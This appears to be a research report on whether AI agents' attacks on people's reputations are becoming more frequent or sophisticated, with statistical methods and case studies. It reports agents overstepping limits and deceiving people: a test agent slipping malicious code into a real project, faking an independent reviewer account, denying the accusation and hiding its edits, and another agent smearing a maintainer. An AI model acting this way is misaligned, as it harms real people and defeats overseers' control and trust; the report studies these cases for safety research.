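The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to find and remove sexual images of children online, first found AI-generated ones in spring 2023. The following year, Computing's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images on internet reaching “tipping point”* quoted an IWF analyst as saying "it feels like we are at a tipping point". He was right, but the size of the increase depends on which figure we use. The table combines counts from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* with the growth rate for all items from the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI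 child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). We calculated the figures for still images by subtracting the videos from the totals.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | +14% |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| AI still images | about 7,000 | about 4,600 | −34% |

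The combined total hid a switch from still images to video, which was more often of the most severe kind. Actionable reports had risen by 380% in 2024, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), so someone watching only the total might have seen a 14% rise in the number of items as a sharp slowdown. The fall in still images did not last. The IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in the whole of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

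The half-year figures gave an earlier warning because they separated videos from images. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the IWF had found 1,286 AI videos by the end of June 2025, compared with two in the same period of 2024. The release of several open-source video models in 2025 may have been an even earlier sign, since an observer could have noticed it before any of the videos turned up. The IWF's analysts saw offenders adopt these models immediately, though the charity says only that the models "may also have contributed" to the rise.

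The IWF warns that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look. Reports from victims are less vulnerable to this problem. Since 2025, children who use the IWF's Report Remove service to report sexual images of themselves have been able to say whether they think the images are fake. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 397 reports involving suspected fakes in 2025 and 420 in the first six months of 2026, roughly double the rate. Some of that increase could come from more children knowing about the service, since reports of all kinds had already risen by 66% in 2025, according to the IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026). Even so, analysts' searches and children's reports both show an increase.

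Unlike a political deepfake, this material does not have to fool anyone to cause harm. A child is humiliated when classmates pass around a fake nude of them, even if everyone knows it's fake. The producers also don't need to reach a mass audience, and many of their tools run on private computers.

### Fraud and extortion

In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. That was about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Most of the money, $632 million, went to investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Scams that use a cloned voice to imitate a relative in distress accounted for a little over $5 million, despite the attention they receive.

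On these figures, AI does not explain most of the recent growth in online fraud. Total reported losses rose from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $20.9 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. Even if AI-related losses had been zero in 2024, the $893 million reported for 2025 would account for only about a fifth of the increase. True AI-related losses could be much higher, since the FBI says it may be undercounting, and victims who don't realise a voice was cloned have no reason to mention AI.

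Online fraud had been growing for decades before these tools existed. The centre received roughly 2,000 complaints a month in its early years and more than 2,000 a day in the five years up to the FBI's 2024 report. Much of that growth presumably reflects the spread of the internet, and the totals do not show whether the average user became more likely to be a victim. But they show no sign of fraud levelling off.

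We can't yet say whether AI-assisted fraud is accelerating, because there is only one year of data. If the FBI had started counting in 2023, we would now have three years. Anyone tracking reputational attacks by agents faces the same problem, which is a reason to start counting while the numbers are still small.

Extortion is the closest of these crimes to a coercive reputational attack. In "sextortion", someone threatens to publish a victim's sexual images unless the victim pays or sends more. Report Remove received 394 reports of it in 2025, up 34%, according to the IWF's *Children in UK report online sextortion attempts in record numbers* (2026). The IWF has since announced that reports in the first half of 2026 exceeded that total. These figures cover both real and fake images, so they don't measure the effect of AI, but they show that extortion based on threats to a person's reputation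 can keep growing when each threat needs to frighten only one victim.

### What separated the cases

The table compares the four kinds of abuse with agents' reputational attacks. The entries are this report's own judgements.

| Kind of abuse | Can anyone filter it centrally? | Who has to believe it? | Does it pay? | Does it hurt if nobody believes it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Yes, email providers | A few recipients out of many | Yes | Slightly |
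| Election deepfakes | Partly | Many voters | Rarely | Slightly |
| Sexualised deepfakes | Poorly | Nobody | Sometimes | Yes |
| AI-assisted fraud | Partly | One victim | Yes | No |
| Agents' reputational attacks | Partly | Anyone from one employer to the general public | Not usually | Sometimes |

The size of the audience seems to matter more than profit, which can't explain the differences alone because spam and fraud are both profitable. The election deepfakes had to persuade a large public that was hearing from both sides, whereas a fraudster or extortionist can focus on one frightened person who hears from nobody else.

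Reputational attacks can take either form. A public post like MJ Rathbun's resembles an election deepfake, because it competes for attention and its target can answer it. A private letter to the target's employer, or a threat to send one, is much more like fraud or sextortion. Central filtering would also work less well against private messages like these than against spam. Filters can recognise spam partly because senders distribute huge numbers of nearly identical messages, whereas an agent can write a single original letter. If these comparisons hold, public attacks are likely to become a nuisance that most people learn to ignore, and private ones are more likely to escalate. The share of attacks that agents make in private would then be worth tracking, although private attacks are the hardest to count.

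Cost may matter more for reputational attacks than it did in elections. A campaign would pay a few hundred dollars to embarrass a presidential candidate, but almost nobody would have paid a researcher to spend a day reading through a volunteer maintainer's coding history. The effort required probably protected obscure targets, and agents remove that protection. This is the main reason to doubt that the reassuring result of 2024 applies to people like Shambaugh.

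An accusation that no one believes usually does little damage beyond the time spent dealing with it, but an agent could also do harm without persuading anyone, by adding a sexualised fake or publishing true, embarrassing facts. A rise in the share of attacks that contain such material would therefore be a worse sign than a rise in the number of angry posts.

These conclusions rest on four cases, chosen after their outcomes were at least partly known. With so few cases, almost any difference between them can look like the cause. The selection is also biased towards abuse that grew, because charities and police forces set up long-running counts of problems that are already serious, and threats that died out early tend to leave no figures. The election result covers a single year, and video generators have improved a great deal since then.

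In all four cases, people decided whether to attack. Fraudsters give up on a method that stops making money, and political consultants worry about prosecution. The AI agent MJ Rathbun had no money to gain or career to lose. Those pressures could have affected it only through its anonymous operator, so they may do little to prevent attacks that agents start by themselves.

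## Are the attacks becoming more frequent?

Nobody can say yet, because nobody seems to be counting these attacks. On 14 November 2026, nine months after the MJ Rathbun case, Matias was still appealing for examples of harassment by agents and asked, "Is anyone collecting examples?" Several organisations collect reports of harm caused by AI systems, and one research team has published a steep growth figure, but none of them measures how often agents attack people's reputations.

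### What the trackers count

The best-known list is the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that relies heavily on news reports. Its entry for the MJ Rathbun case, *Incident 1373* (2026), has "Allegedly" in the title and links to six reports, four of which are Shambaugh's own blog posts. According to the entry, nobody has identified the operator or the underlying model.

The database counts incidents rather than reports, so heavy coverage of one attack does not inflate the total. But it lists a new case as a "variant" of an existing incident if the two share the same causes, harms and AI system, so a second attack might not raise the total either. If another OpenClaw agent smeared another maintainer, the editors could reasonably file it under Incident 1373. This approach suits a catalogue of the ways AI can go wrong, but it makes the total a poor measure of how often attacks happen.

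The database also has no obvious place for such cases. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents added between May and July into ten themes. An agent's smear would fit under either agents and cybersecurity (eleven incidents) or privacy, identity and reputation (twelve). Atherton, who edits the database, warns against reading the themes as measures of frequency, because they partly reflect what he chose to research. This batch has a large cluster from Kosovo because he noticed some election fakes there and searched back through the local press. Entries can also arrive late. This batch includes a case from February, in which an OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails and ignored her orders to stop.

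The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger monitor that draws on news articles and lists about 18,700 incidents and hazards. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share could fall simply because newspapers publish more about AI companies' finances. The monitor can also count the same events twice. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) covers press reports on a study of nearly 700 incidents, and OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers later figures from the same project. Each entry adds one to the total, and any of the underlying incidents that made the news separately would add another.

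MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports, so it adds labels but no new cases. MIT reports that the share of incidents in the closest category, "Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation", rose every year from 2021 to 2025. However, that category includes voice-cloning scams, which have little in common with an agent's retaliatory attack on someone's reputation.

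METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It grades them by how far the agent overstepped and how well it hid this, not by the harm done to other people. An agent that attacked a stranger with its operator's approval would not be included. The list also depends on disclosure, since 18 cases come from METR's own tests and 21 from documents Anthropic published about its models.

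### The fivefold rise in "scheming"

The steepest growth figure comes from *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which searched posts on X for real cases of scheming. The paper defines scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend, but it also counts behaviour that was only covert or only contrary to their intentions. All three researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and the British government's AI Security Institute funded the study.

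The researchers collected 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a chat. A less capable language model discarded about 95% of them, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. Merging duplicates among the 895 posts that scored at least 5 left 698 incidents from the five months to 12 March 2026. In a test on 52 posts, Claude's agreement with the human consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.70 between the two human reviewers.

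The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of 1.7 and negative posts about AI by 1.3, so more discussion of misbehaving AI can't explain the whole increase. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that people may have been running more agents, using them more heavily or sharing better evidence. OpenClaw came out early in the period and became popular towards the end of it. The researchers don't know how many times a model could have schemed and did not, so they can't say whether models became more likely to scheme when they could.

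The figure is even less informative about reputational attacks. Most of the incidents described involve agents that deleted files, lied about finishing work or gave themselves extra permissions. MJ Rathbun's attack was the only incident to score 8, and none scored 9. The total would have risen almost fivefold even if that had been the only reputational attack among the 698.

The growth doesn't seem to have continued at that pace either. The same centre now runs a Loss of Control Observatory, which recorded more than 300 incidents in July, according to Eastern Eye, close to the 319 in the month to 12 March. At the earlier pace, July's count would have been about 2,000. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that describes the Guardian's chart of the data, says the count fell for a few months after March and then surged. Measuring growth from the low point in June gives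 an alarming figure, but the spring fall might only mean that people lost interest in posting about their agents.

### The cases so far

A confirmed case needs evidence that an agent made the attack and that no human ordered it. No case meets that standard, because no outsider has seen all the instructions that MJ Rathbun received. By a looser standard, there is one probable case and one doubtful one.

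The doubtful case happened on Wikipedia in March. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an agent built with Claude and OpenClaw wrote several new articles under that name. Volunteers flagged its writing as AI-generated on 6 March. The agent admitted it was an AI, and an editor blocked it. Several days later it used its talk page, the only page it could still edit, to answer a question about its purpose. Another editor then posted a string of characters meant to make Claude stop working.

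The agent responded by complaining about that editor's conduct, alleging harassment and objecting to the word "clanker", an insult for robots. It could not file a formal complaint itself, so it asked uninvolved editors to file one. After losing access to the talk page, it wrote on its own blog that the block was fair, but portrayed the editors who had questioned it as hostile. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent's complaint about being "interrogated about whether I was real enough to have made those choices". The agent also posted a warning to other agents on Moltbook.

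The blog post is weak evidence of an agent acting alone. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that the agent's operator told 404 Media he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience. The complaint is better evidence, because his remark was only about writing up the experience. But the editor whom the agent had accused found that the operator had changed the agent's code between the first and second attempts to stop it, so the operator was evidently paying attention at the time. The complaint was also very mild. It barely fits the definition of a reputational attack, since it accused one editor of misconduct and asked for action against them.

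Two later incidents resemble reputational attacks but don't qualify. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. The tip went to spam and never reached the police, and AP does not mention any accusation against a named person.

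The other incident took place in the summer, during a test by the AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had to break into a simulated network, and it created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malware. Anthropic found it very hard to steer the model away from this, even after telling it that real people were involved. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and that some of its prompts were misconfigured. The model tried to influence the maintainer through deception rather than by publishing anything damaging about them.

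The verdicts in the table are this report's own.

| Date in 2026 | Agent | What it did | Evidence that it acted alone | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | MJ Rathbun | Published an attack on a maintainer | Activity log, persona file and the operator's anonymous denial | Probable |
| March | TomWikiAssist | Accused an editor of misconduct, then blogged about the editors | The operator may have suggested the blogging; little evidence either way about the complaint | Doubtful |
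| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sent police a false tip | Anthropic's account of the task | Not an attack on a known target |
| Summer | Mythos 5 | Used fake identities to pressure a maintainer | Anthropic's review of a test run | Deception, with no known smear |

The list is probably incomplete. But reporters have known since February that such a story would attract readers, and if conspicuous attacks had become many times more common, more targets would probably have come forward by November. The shortage of cases is therefore mild evidence against explosive growth in public attacks, but it provides almost no evidence about private ones.

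### What distorts the record

Press counts could fall while attacks rise, because news coverage favours novelty. Shambaugh knew of no case before his own, and later attacks of the same kind won't get the same attention. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents they had identified. They suspect that the news favours stories that are novel, emotional or about a particular person, and the MJ Rathbun case was all three.

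The record also depends on victims knowing what happened and being willing to talk about it. Shambaugh wrote about his case repeatedly under his own name. Someone whom an agent accuses of having an affair has good reason to keep quiet, and someone who loses a job offer because of a private email may never find out why.

Some reports are fake or misleading. Screenshots are easy to doctor, and a person can tell an agent to do something outrageous and then act surprised. Some Wikipedia editors suspected that TomWikiAssist was a hoax. One of them replied that it made no difference, because Wikipedia would have to respond the same way to a human pretending to be an agent. That is reasonable for deciding whom to block, but anyone counting incidents has to distinguish agents from humans pretending to be agents.

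The most serious gap in the data is the number of agents that could have attacked someone. On 19 March, Wikipedia's editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings but stopped once it was blocked. The Wikipedian's article gave it a paragraph, but most agents that don't retaliate when rejected will get no coverage. Estimating how often agents retaliate requires counting those that don't, and two blocked agents are far too few.

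### How many cases would show a doubling?

Even a perfect record of attacks can't show a trend until it has enough cases. Suppose we compare two periods of equal length, such as this year and next. If the true rate stays the same, each incident is equally likely to fall in either period. If the rate doubles, each incident has a two-thirds chance of falling in the second. We then test whether the second period's share of incidents is too far above one half to be luck.

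Two conventions set the strictness of the test. It should give a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and it should detect a real doubling 80% of the time. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842, and the standard approximation for the total number of incidents is:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(½ × ½) + 0.842 × √(⅔ × ⅓)) ÷ (⅔ − ½)]² ≈ 54

Detecting a doubling in attacks from one period to the next takes roughly 54 incidents, with 18 in the first period and 36 in the second. Detecting a quadrupling takes about 16 incidents in total, and detecting a 50% increase takes about 150.

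With fewer than five incidents, no pattern can pass the test. Even if four incidents all fell in the second period, the probability of that happening by chance would be ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 6%. Two cases in nine months are therefore too few to tell whether attacks are becoming more or less frequent.

The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent. If agents or people copy one another, attacks will come in bursts and we will need a larger sample. For example, if the bursts double the variance, we will need 108 incidents instead of 54.

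A larger sample reduces the role of luck but does nothing about bias. In this invented example, the number of reports quadruples in both versions of the second year:

| | First year | Second year, if attacks double | Second year, if attacks don't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual attacks | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Share that anyone reports | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 10 | 40 | 40 |

Both columns for the second year would pass the significance test easily. Only some knowledge of the reporting share can tell them apart.

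### A measure that would work

This report proposes counting confirmed autonomous attacks per million agent-days. An agent-day is one agent that is able to publish, running for one day. Whoever keeps the count should write down the rules before collecting any cases:

- The case meets the definition of a reputational attack given at the start.
- Logs, or an operator who can show the full instructions, establish that no human asked for the attack. Cases without that evidence go into separate columns for probable, human-directed and unknown.
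- One campaign against one target counts once, but a similar attack on somebody else counts again.
- The date is the day of the attack. The Philadelphia tip became public almost three months after it happened, so counting by date of disclosure would distort short-term trends.

The search effort has to stay constant too, with the same search terms on the same sites for the same number of hours each month. If the team adds a source, it should run the old and new searches side by side for a while to see how much of any increase comes from the new source.

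Comparing two independent searches can also give a rough estimate of how many attacks both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 attacks and another finds 15, with 5 on both lists. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's cases, so it has probably found about a quarter of all cases, which suggests 60 in total. Together the teams found 30, so they probably missed about 30 more. But if both teams rely on the same newspapers, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

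The number of agent-days is much harder to find, so a narrower measure might be more practical at first. GitHub and Wikipedia keep public histories, so a team could sample known agents whose contributions people had rejected, follow each for a month, and count how many attacked the person who rejected their work. The sample would miss agents pretending to be human, but it would at least include agents that didn't attack.

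If 100,000 agents run all year and make 10 attacks between them, the rate is 0.27 per million agent-days. The total number of attacks should appear beside the rate, since the total can rise while the rate falls.

### What reporting laws would add

A legal duty to report incidents could supply evidence that outsiders can't get. For example, developers may have logs of the prompts a model received, which could show whether someone ordered an attack. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported within 2 to 15 days. They consider this too slow for an emergency, but it is fast enough to track whether attacks are becoming more frequent.

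The word "serious" is a bigger obstacle. A blog post that makes its target lose a day's work would probably not qualify, so a legal register could remain empty while minor attacks became common. OpenAI's voluntary promise is broader in this respect, since the company will disclose unauthorised actions by its models even when they harmed nobody, according to AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026).

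Neither approach would reliably catch a case like MJ Rathbun's. The operator had spread the agent's work across several companies' models, so each company could report only the part it saw. If an agent runs on an open-weight model on a private computer, the operator might be the only person able to report the attack, and has the most reason not to report it.

New reporting duties would also raise the figures at first, because companies will file more reports once they have to, or have promised to, whether or not agents are behaving any worse. Analysts should keep those reports in a separate series and look for growth only after the first year or so.

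## Are the attacks becoming more sophisticated?

A case from July 2026 was more elaborate than any on record in February, but it is weak evidence that reputational attacks are becoming more sophisticated. The agent invented several people to pressure a stranger. This wasn't a reputational attack, and it happened during a security test with deliberately few restrictions. Comparing such different cases requires a common scale.

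### A scale for severity

This report proposes five levels:

| Level | Kind of attack | What has to be visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generic insulting post | An insult or accusation about an identifiable person that draws only on the dispute itself |
| 2 | Post built on research | At least one claim about the target that the agent found, or pretended to find, outside the dispute |
| 3 | Several invented identities or channels | Two or more accounts posing as different people, or separate versions of the accusation sent to different audiences |
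| 4 | Private threat or demand | A message telling the target what to do and what will happen otherwise |
| 5 | Sustained campaign | More than a day of activity, a change of tactics after someone objects, and at least one piece of fabricated evidence |

Each attack receives the highest level whose criterion it meets, even if it doesn't meet the criterion for a lower one. Two people should score each case separately, without knowing its date or which model was involved, because anyone who expects attacks to get worse may give later ones higher scores. If part of the record is missing, the score should be the minimum that the surviving evidence supports, such as "at least level 2".

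The levels rank how bad an attack is for its target, which is not quite the same as how much skill it takes. A one-line threat to email someone's employer is easier to write than a researched blog post, but most people would find the threat more frightening. So scorers should also record which skills the agent used.

### The worst attack and the typical attack

The highest level reached will tend to rise as the number of attacks grows, even if the average attack is no more sophisticated than before. Suppose the share of attacks that reach level 5 stays at 1 in 100. The chance of seeing at least one is 10% after 10 attacks, 63% after 100 and almost 100% after 1,000. A new record still matters because it proves that an agent can carry out an attack at that level, and others may copy it.

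The typical level can be just as misleading. In this invented example, the number of attacks at level 3 or above grows fivefold while the median attack becomes cruder:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 40 | 300 |
| Level 2 | 50 | 150 |
| Level 3 or above | 10 | 50 |
| Median level | 2 | 1 |

The share at level 3 or above is 10% in both years. Only the separate counts show that five times as many people are facing a serious attack. If the attacks are self-limiting, we would expect the count at the upper levels to flatten eventually, even if an occasional case sets a new record.

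The reporting biases that distort the number of attacks also distort how sophisticated the attacks appear. News coverage makes them seem more sophisticated than they are, while the silence of people threatened in private has the opposite effect, and we can't assume that the two cancel out.

### The AISI incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new models can do at their most capable. In July 2026, it was comparing two simulated computer networks by having AI agents try to break into them, in 122 runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, targeting real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

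Most of the 19 actions were part of one effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It searched the internet for terms related to the exercise and found an unrelated public software project. It wrongly reasoned that slipping malicious code into the project would get it into the simulated network. It then researched the project's maintainers and submitted a bug fix with the malicious code hidden inside.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malicious code and publicly warned the maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent denied the accusation and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent went through three versions of the code, replacing each one after someone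 objected.

The agent also controlled a second account, which posed as a user of the software who had checked the code and found nothing wrong. The first account thanked the second for its "independent verification". Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning, in which the model planned to wait a few minutes before posting the second comment so that the two would not look coordinated.

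The agent privately sent the maintainers emails and files under invented names. Some carried malicious code, and others tried to persuade the recipient to approve the change. Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* reports that the agent signed one bug report in Danish to seem more convincing to a maintainer who spoke the language. The agent also considered returning under a new identity.

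These efforts failed. Demir told Reuters that he had begun to doubt his conclusion after both accounts disagreed with him, but he ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it warned that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on people being vigilant.

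AISI cautions that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so they differed from the versions available to the public. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not complete the task without going beyond its limits. Those instructions can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

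These conditions make the incident a poor guide to how often agents will behave this way in ordinary use. They matter much less for judging sophistication, because removing a filter does not give the model new skills, though it may reveal ones it already had.

### What the run counts show

AISI did 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the ten problem runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine involved Mythos 5. We calculated the shares and intervals in the table from those counts.

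| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| **All** | **122** | **10** | **8%** | **4–14%** |

The intervals are too narrow because they assume that the runs did not influence one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so a single agent's decision may have contributed to several of the ten problem runs. If this doubled the variance, the overall interval would widen to about 4–18%. Nobody has published an estimate of how strong the influence was.

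If the runs had been independent, a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. But The Hacker News points out that AISI has not shown that it tested the two models under the same conditions, so the gap may partly come from differences in the testing.

The 21% figure is also a poor measure of deception. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, four Mythos 5 runs used public services to connect their attack tools to the internet, which puts no pressure on anyone. One run carried out the campaign against the maintainer. Counting only that run gives Mythos 5 a rate of 1 in 43, or about 2%, but a rate based on one event could easily be several times too high or too low.

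### Did the agent know its targets were real?

In August, AISI could not say whether or when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The reasoning that iTnews quotes is ambiguous, because the model judged it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real" but apparently still concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) tried to settle the question by replaying the incident. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its history into a written summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the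 model continue from the edited summary in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would hurt anyone.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway. It continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 additions, but in only 3 of 25 when the summary also contained a section with instructions not to attack.

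Many of the agent's reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional were bad. For example, it cited a file in his project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Every argument the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the agent to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks.

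The replays make an innocent misunderstanding a less likely explanation for the incident. They don't prove what happened in July, because they were simulated and the researchers relied heavily on the model's own account of its reasoning. The maintainer received the same messages whether the model had classified him as a person or as a character.

None of the published assessments is fully independent. AISI ran the test, and Anthropic, which built the model, published its own analysis after sharing findings with AISI. Anthropic's verdict was still harsh. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic found severe overreach and dishonesty. AISI announced in August that METR would conduct a third-party review, and Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that they were sharing the transcripts with METR for that review. METR does not appear to have published it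 by mid-November.

### Scoring the two cases

The table compares the skills each agent used. We already knew about both cases when we designed the scale, so scoring them shows how the scale works but does not test it.

| | MJ Rathbun | AISI case |
|---|---|---|
| Researched the target | Yes | Yes |
| Posed as several people | No | Yes |
| Applied pressure in private | No | Yes, but with no known threat |
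| Fabricated evidence | Invented some details | Faked an independent review |
| Reaction when challenged | Apologised, but left the post up | Denied it, changed the code and brought in a second account |
| Damaging claims about a person | Yes | Hardly any |
| **Level as a reputational attack** | **2** | **None** |
| **Level of the methods alone** | **2** | **5** |

MJ Rathbun's attack scores at level 2 because the agent searched through Shambaugh's coding history and looked up personal information about him. It used one name throughout, and its GitHub comment doesn't count as a second channel because it only linked to the blog post. The agent also invented details, which is a feature of level 5, but it did not keep up a campaign against Shambaugh or change tactics to get its way.

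The methods in the AISI case meet all three criteria for level 5. The effort lasted about 34 hours, the agent changed its approach when Demir objected, and the second account's review was fabricated evidence. But in its known messages to the maintainers, the agent tried to deceive and persuade them. It did not accuse them of anything or threaten to expose them.

The agent came closest to attacking someone's reputation in its argument with Demir. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent called Demir's warning about its code unfair, and that the second account contradicted him. Anyone who believed the two accounts would have thought that Demir had raised a false alarm. That might have embarrassed him slightly, but it was a by-product of getting the code accepted. A legal analysis by Lowenstein Sandler, an American law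 firm, also treats the case as one of deception. It lists misrepresentation to real people and breach of GitHub's terms among the legal issues, but not defamation.

Most of these skills would transfer easily to a reputational attack. A fake user who vouches for bad code could also vouch for a false accusation. An agent that can write to a maintainer in a suitable language and under a plausible name could write to his employer the same way. Demir's moment of doubt also suggests that two invented people who agree with each other can unsettle someone who is right. Demir could settle the question by running the code, but someone accused of bullying a colleague has no equivalent test.

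The AISI case lacks some elements of a level 5 reputational attack. The agent was not looking for embarrassing facts about anyone, and it made no known threats. MJ Rathbun did find material to use against its target, and the model behind it was probably less capable than Mythos 5. No known case combines what the two agents did, though it's easy to imagine one agent doing both. The AISI agent also made elementary mistakes. It chose its targets because of coincidental matches, and a student saw through it.

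### Why two cases are not a trend

MJ Rathbun had a combative persona file and was free to blog. The AISI agent ran on an unreleased configuration of a restricted model, had orders to break into a network, and in some runs faced a task that looked impossible. Those circumstances could explain the entire difference between the two cases. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Lowenstein Sandler likewise argues that the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI are better read as three separate kinds of failure than as escalating severity.

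The objection is right, because if severity had no trend, the later of two unequal cases would still be the worse one half the time. Seeing two cases in that order can therefore at most double the odds of a rising trend compared with no trend. Three cases would appear in rising order by chance one time in six, and four cases one time in 24. The sequence no longer rises if we include TomWikiAssist's complaint in March, which would score only 1 because it drew on nothing outside the dispute.

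Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a stubborn problem, since they have multibillion-dollar incentives to fix it and haven't managed to. That is a good reason to expect more incidents, but we can't infer from it whether they will become more elaborate.

AISI's testing history is slightly better evidence of change. AISI had given agents internet access in earlier tests but says it had never seen unprompted deception this severe aimed at a real person. More capable models are a plausible reason. But AISI could have missed earlier cases, because it had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour as it happened and was still auditing its older tests when it announced the incident.

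### What would count as a trend

The most direct evidence would be a series of attacks from one kind of setting, such as open-source projects that reject agents' code, found with the same search effort each year. Suppose 10% of attacks reach level 3 or above in the first year. With the same conventions as for detecting a doubling in frequency, we would need about 49 attacks in each year to detect a rise to 30%, and about 157 to detect a rise to 20%. If public cases continue to appear at one or two a year, collecting enough of them will take far too long to serve as a warning.

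Searching developers' own logs would be quicker and would also reveal how many runs passed without incident. Anthropic did this after four incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet during badly configured cybersecurity tests. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed them and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This suggests such behaviour was rare in those tests, if Claude is good at recognising it. Repeating a similar search for accusations against named people for each new model would show whether the worst attacks were becoming more common or only easier to find.

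Developers and institutes could also give every new model the same simulated dispute, with the same permissions and instructions. A fictional maintainer would reject the agent's work, and the agent would have a blog, email and the ability to open accounts. Scorers would record the level it reached in each of several hundred runs. Newer models may behave better only because they recognise the test, a problem that already makes AISI's simulated tests of Mythos 5's successors harder to interpret, so the results should also show how often each model suspected it was being tested. A rise in the share of runs at level 3 or above over four or five successive models from more than one developer would be a trend, and it could appear before anyone outside the test became a target.

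## How well can models persuade or deceive a chosen person?

In text conversations, the best AI models now change people's opinions more than champion debaters do. These models can also identify the people behind many pseudonymous accounts for a few dollars each. But no published test seems to measure whether models can make readers believe a false accusation against a named private individual.

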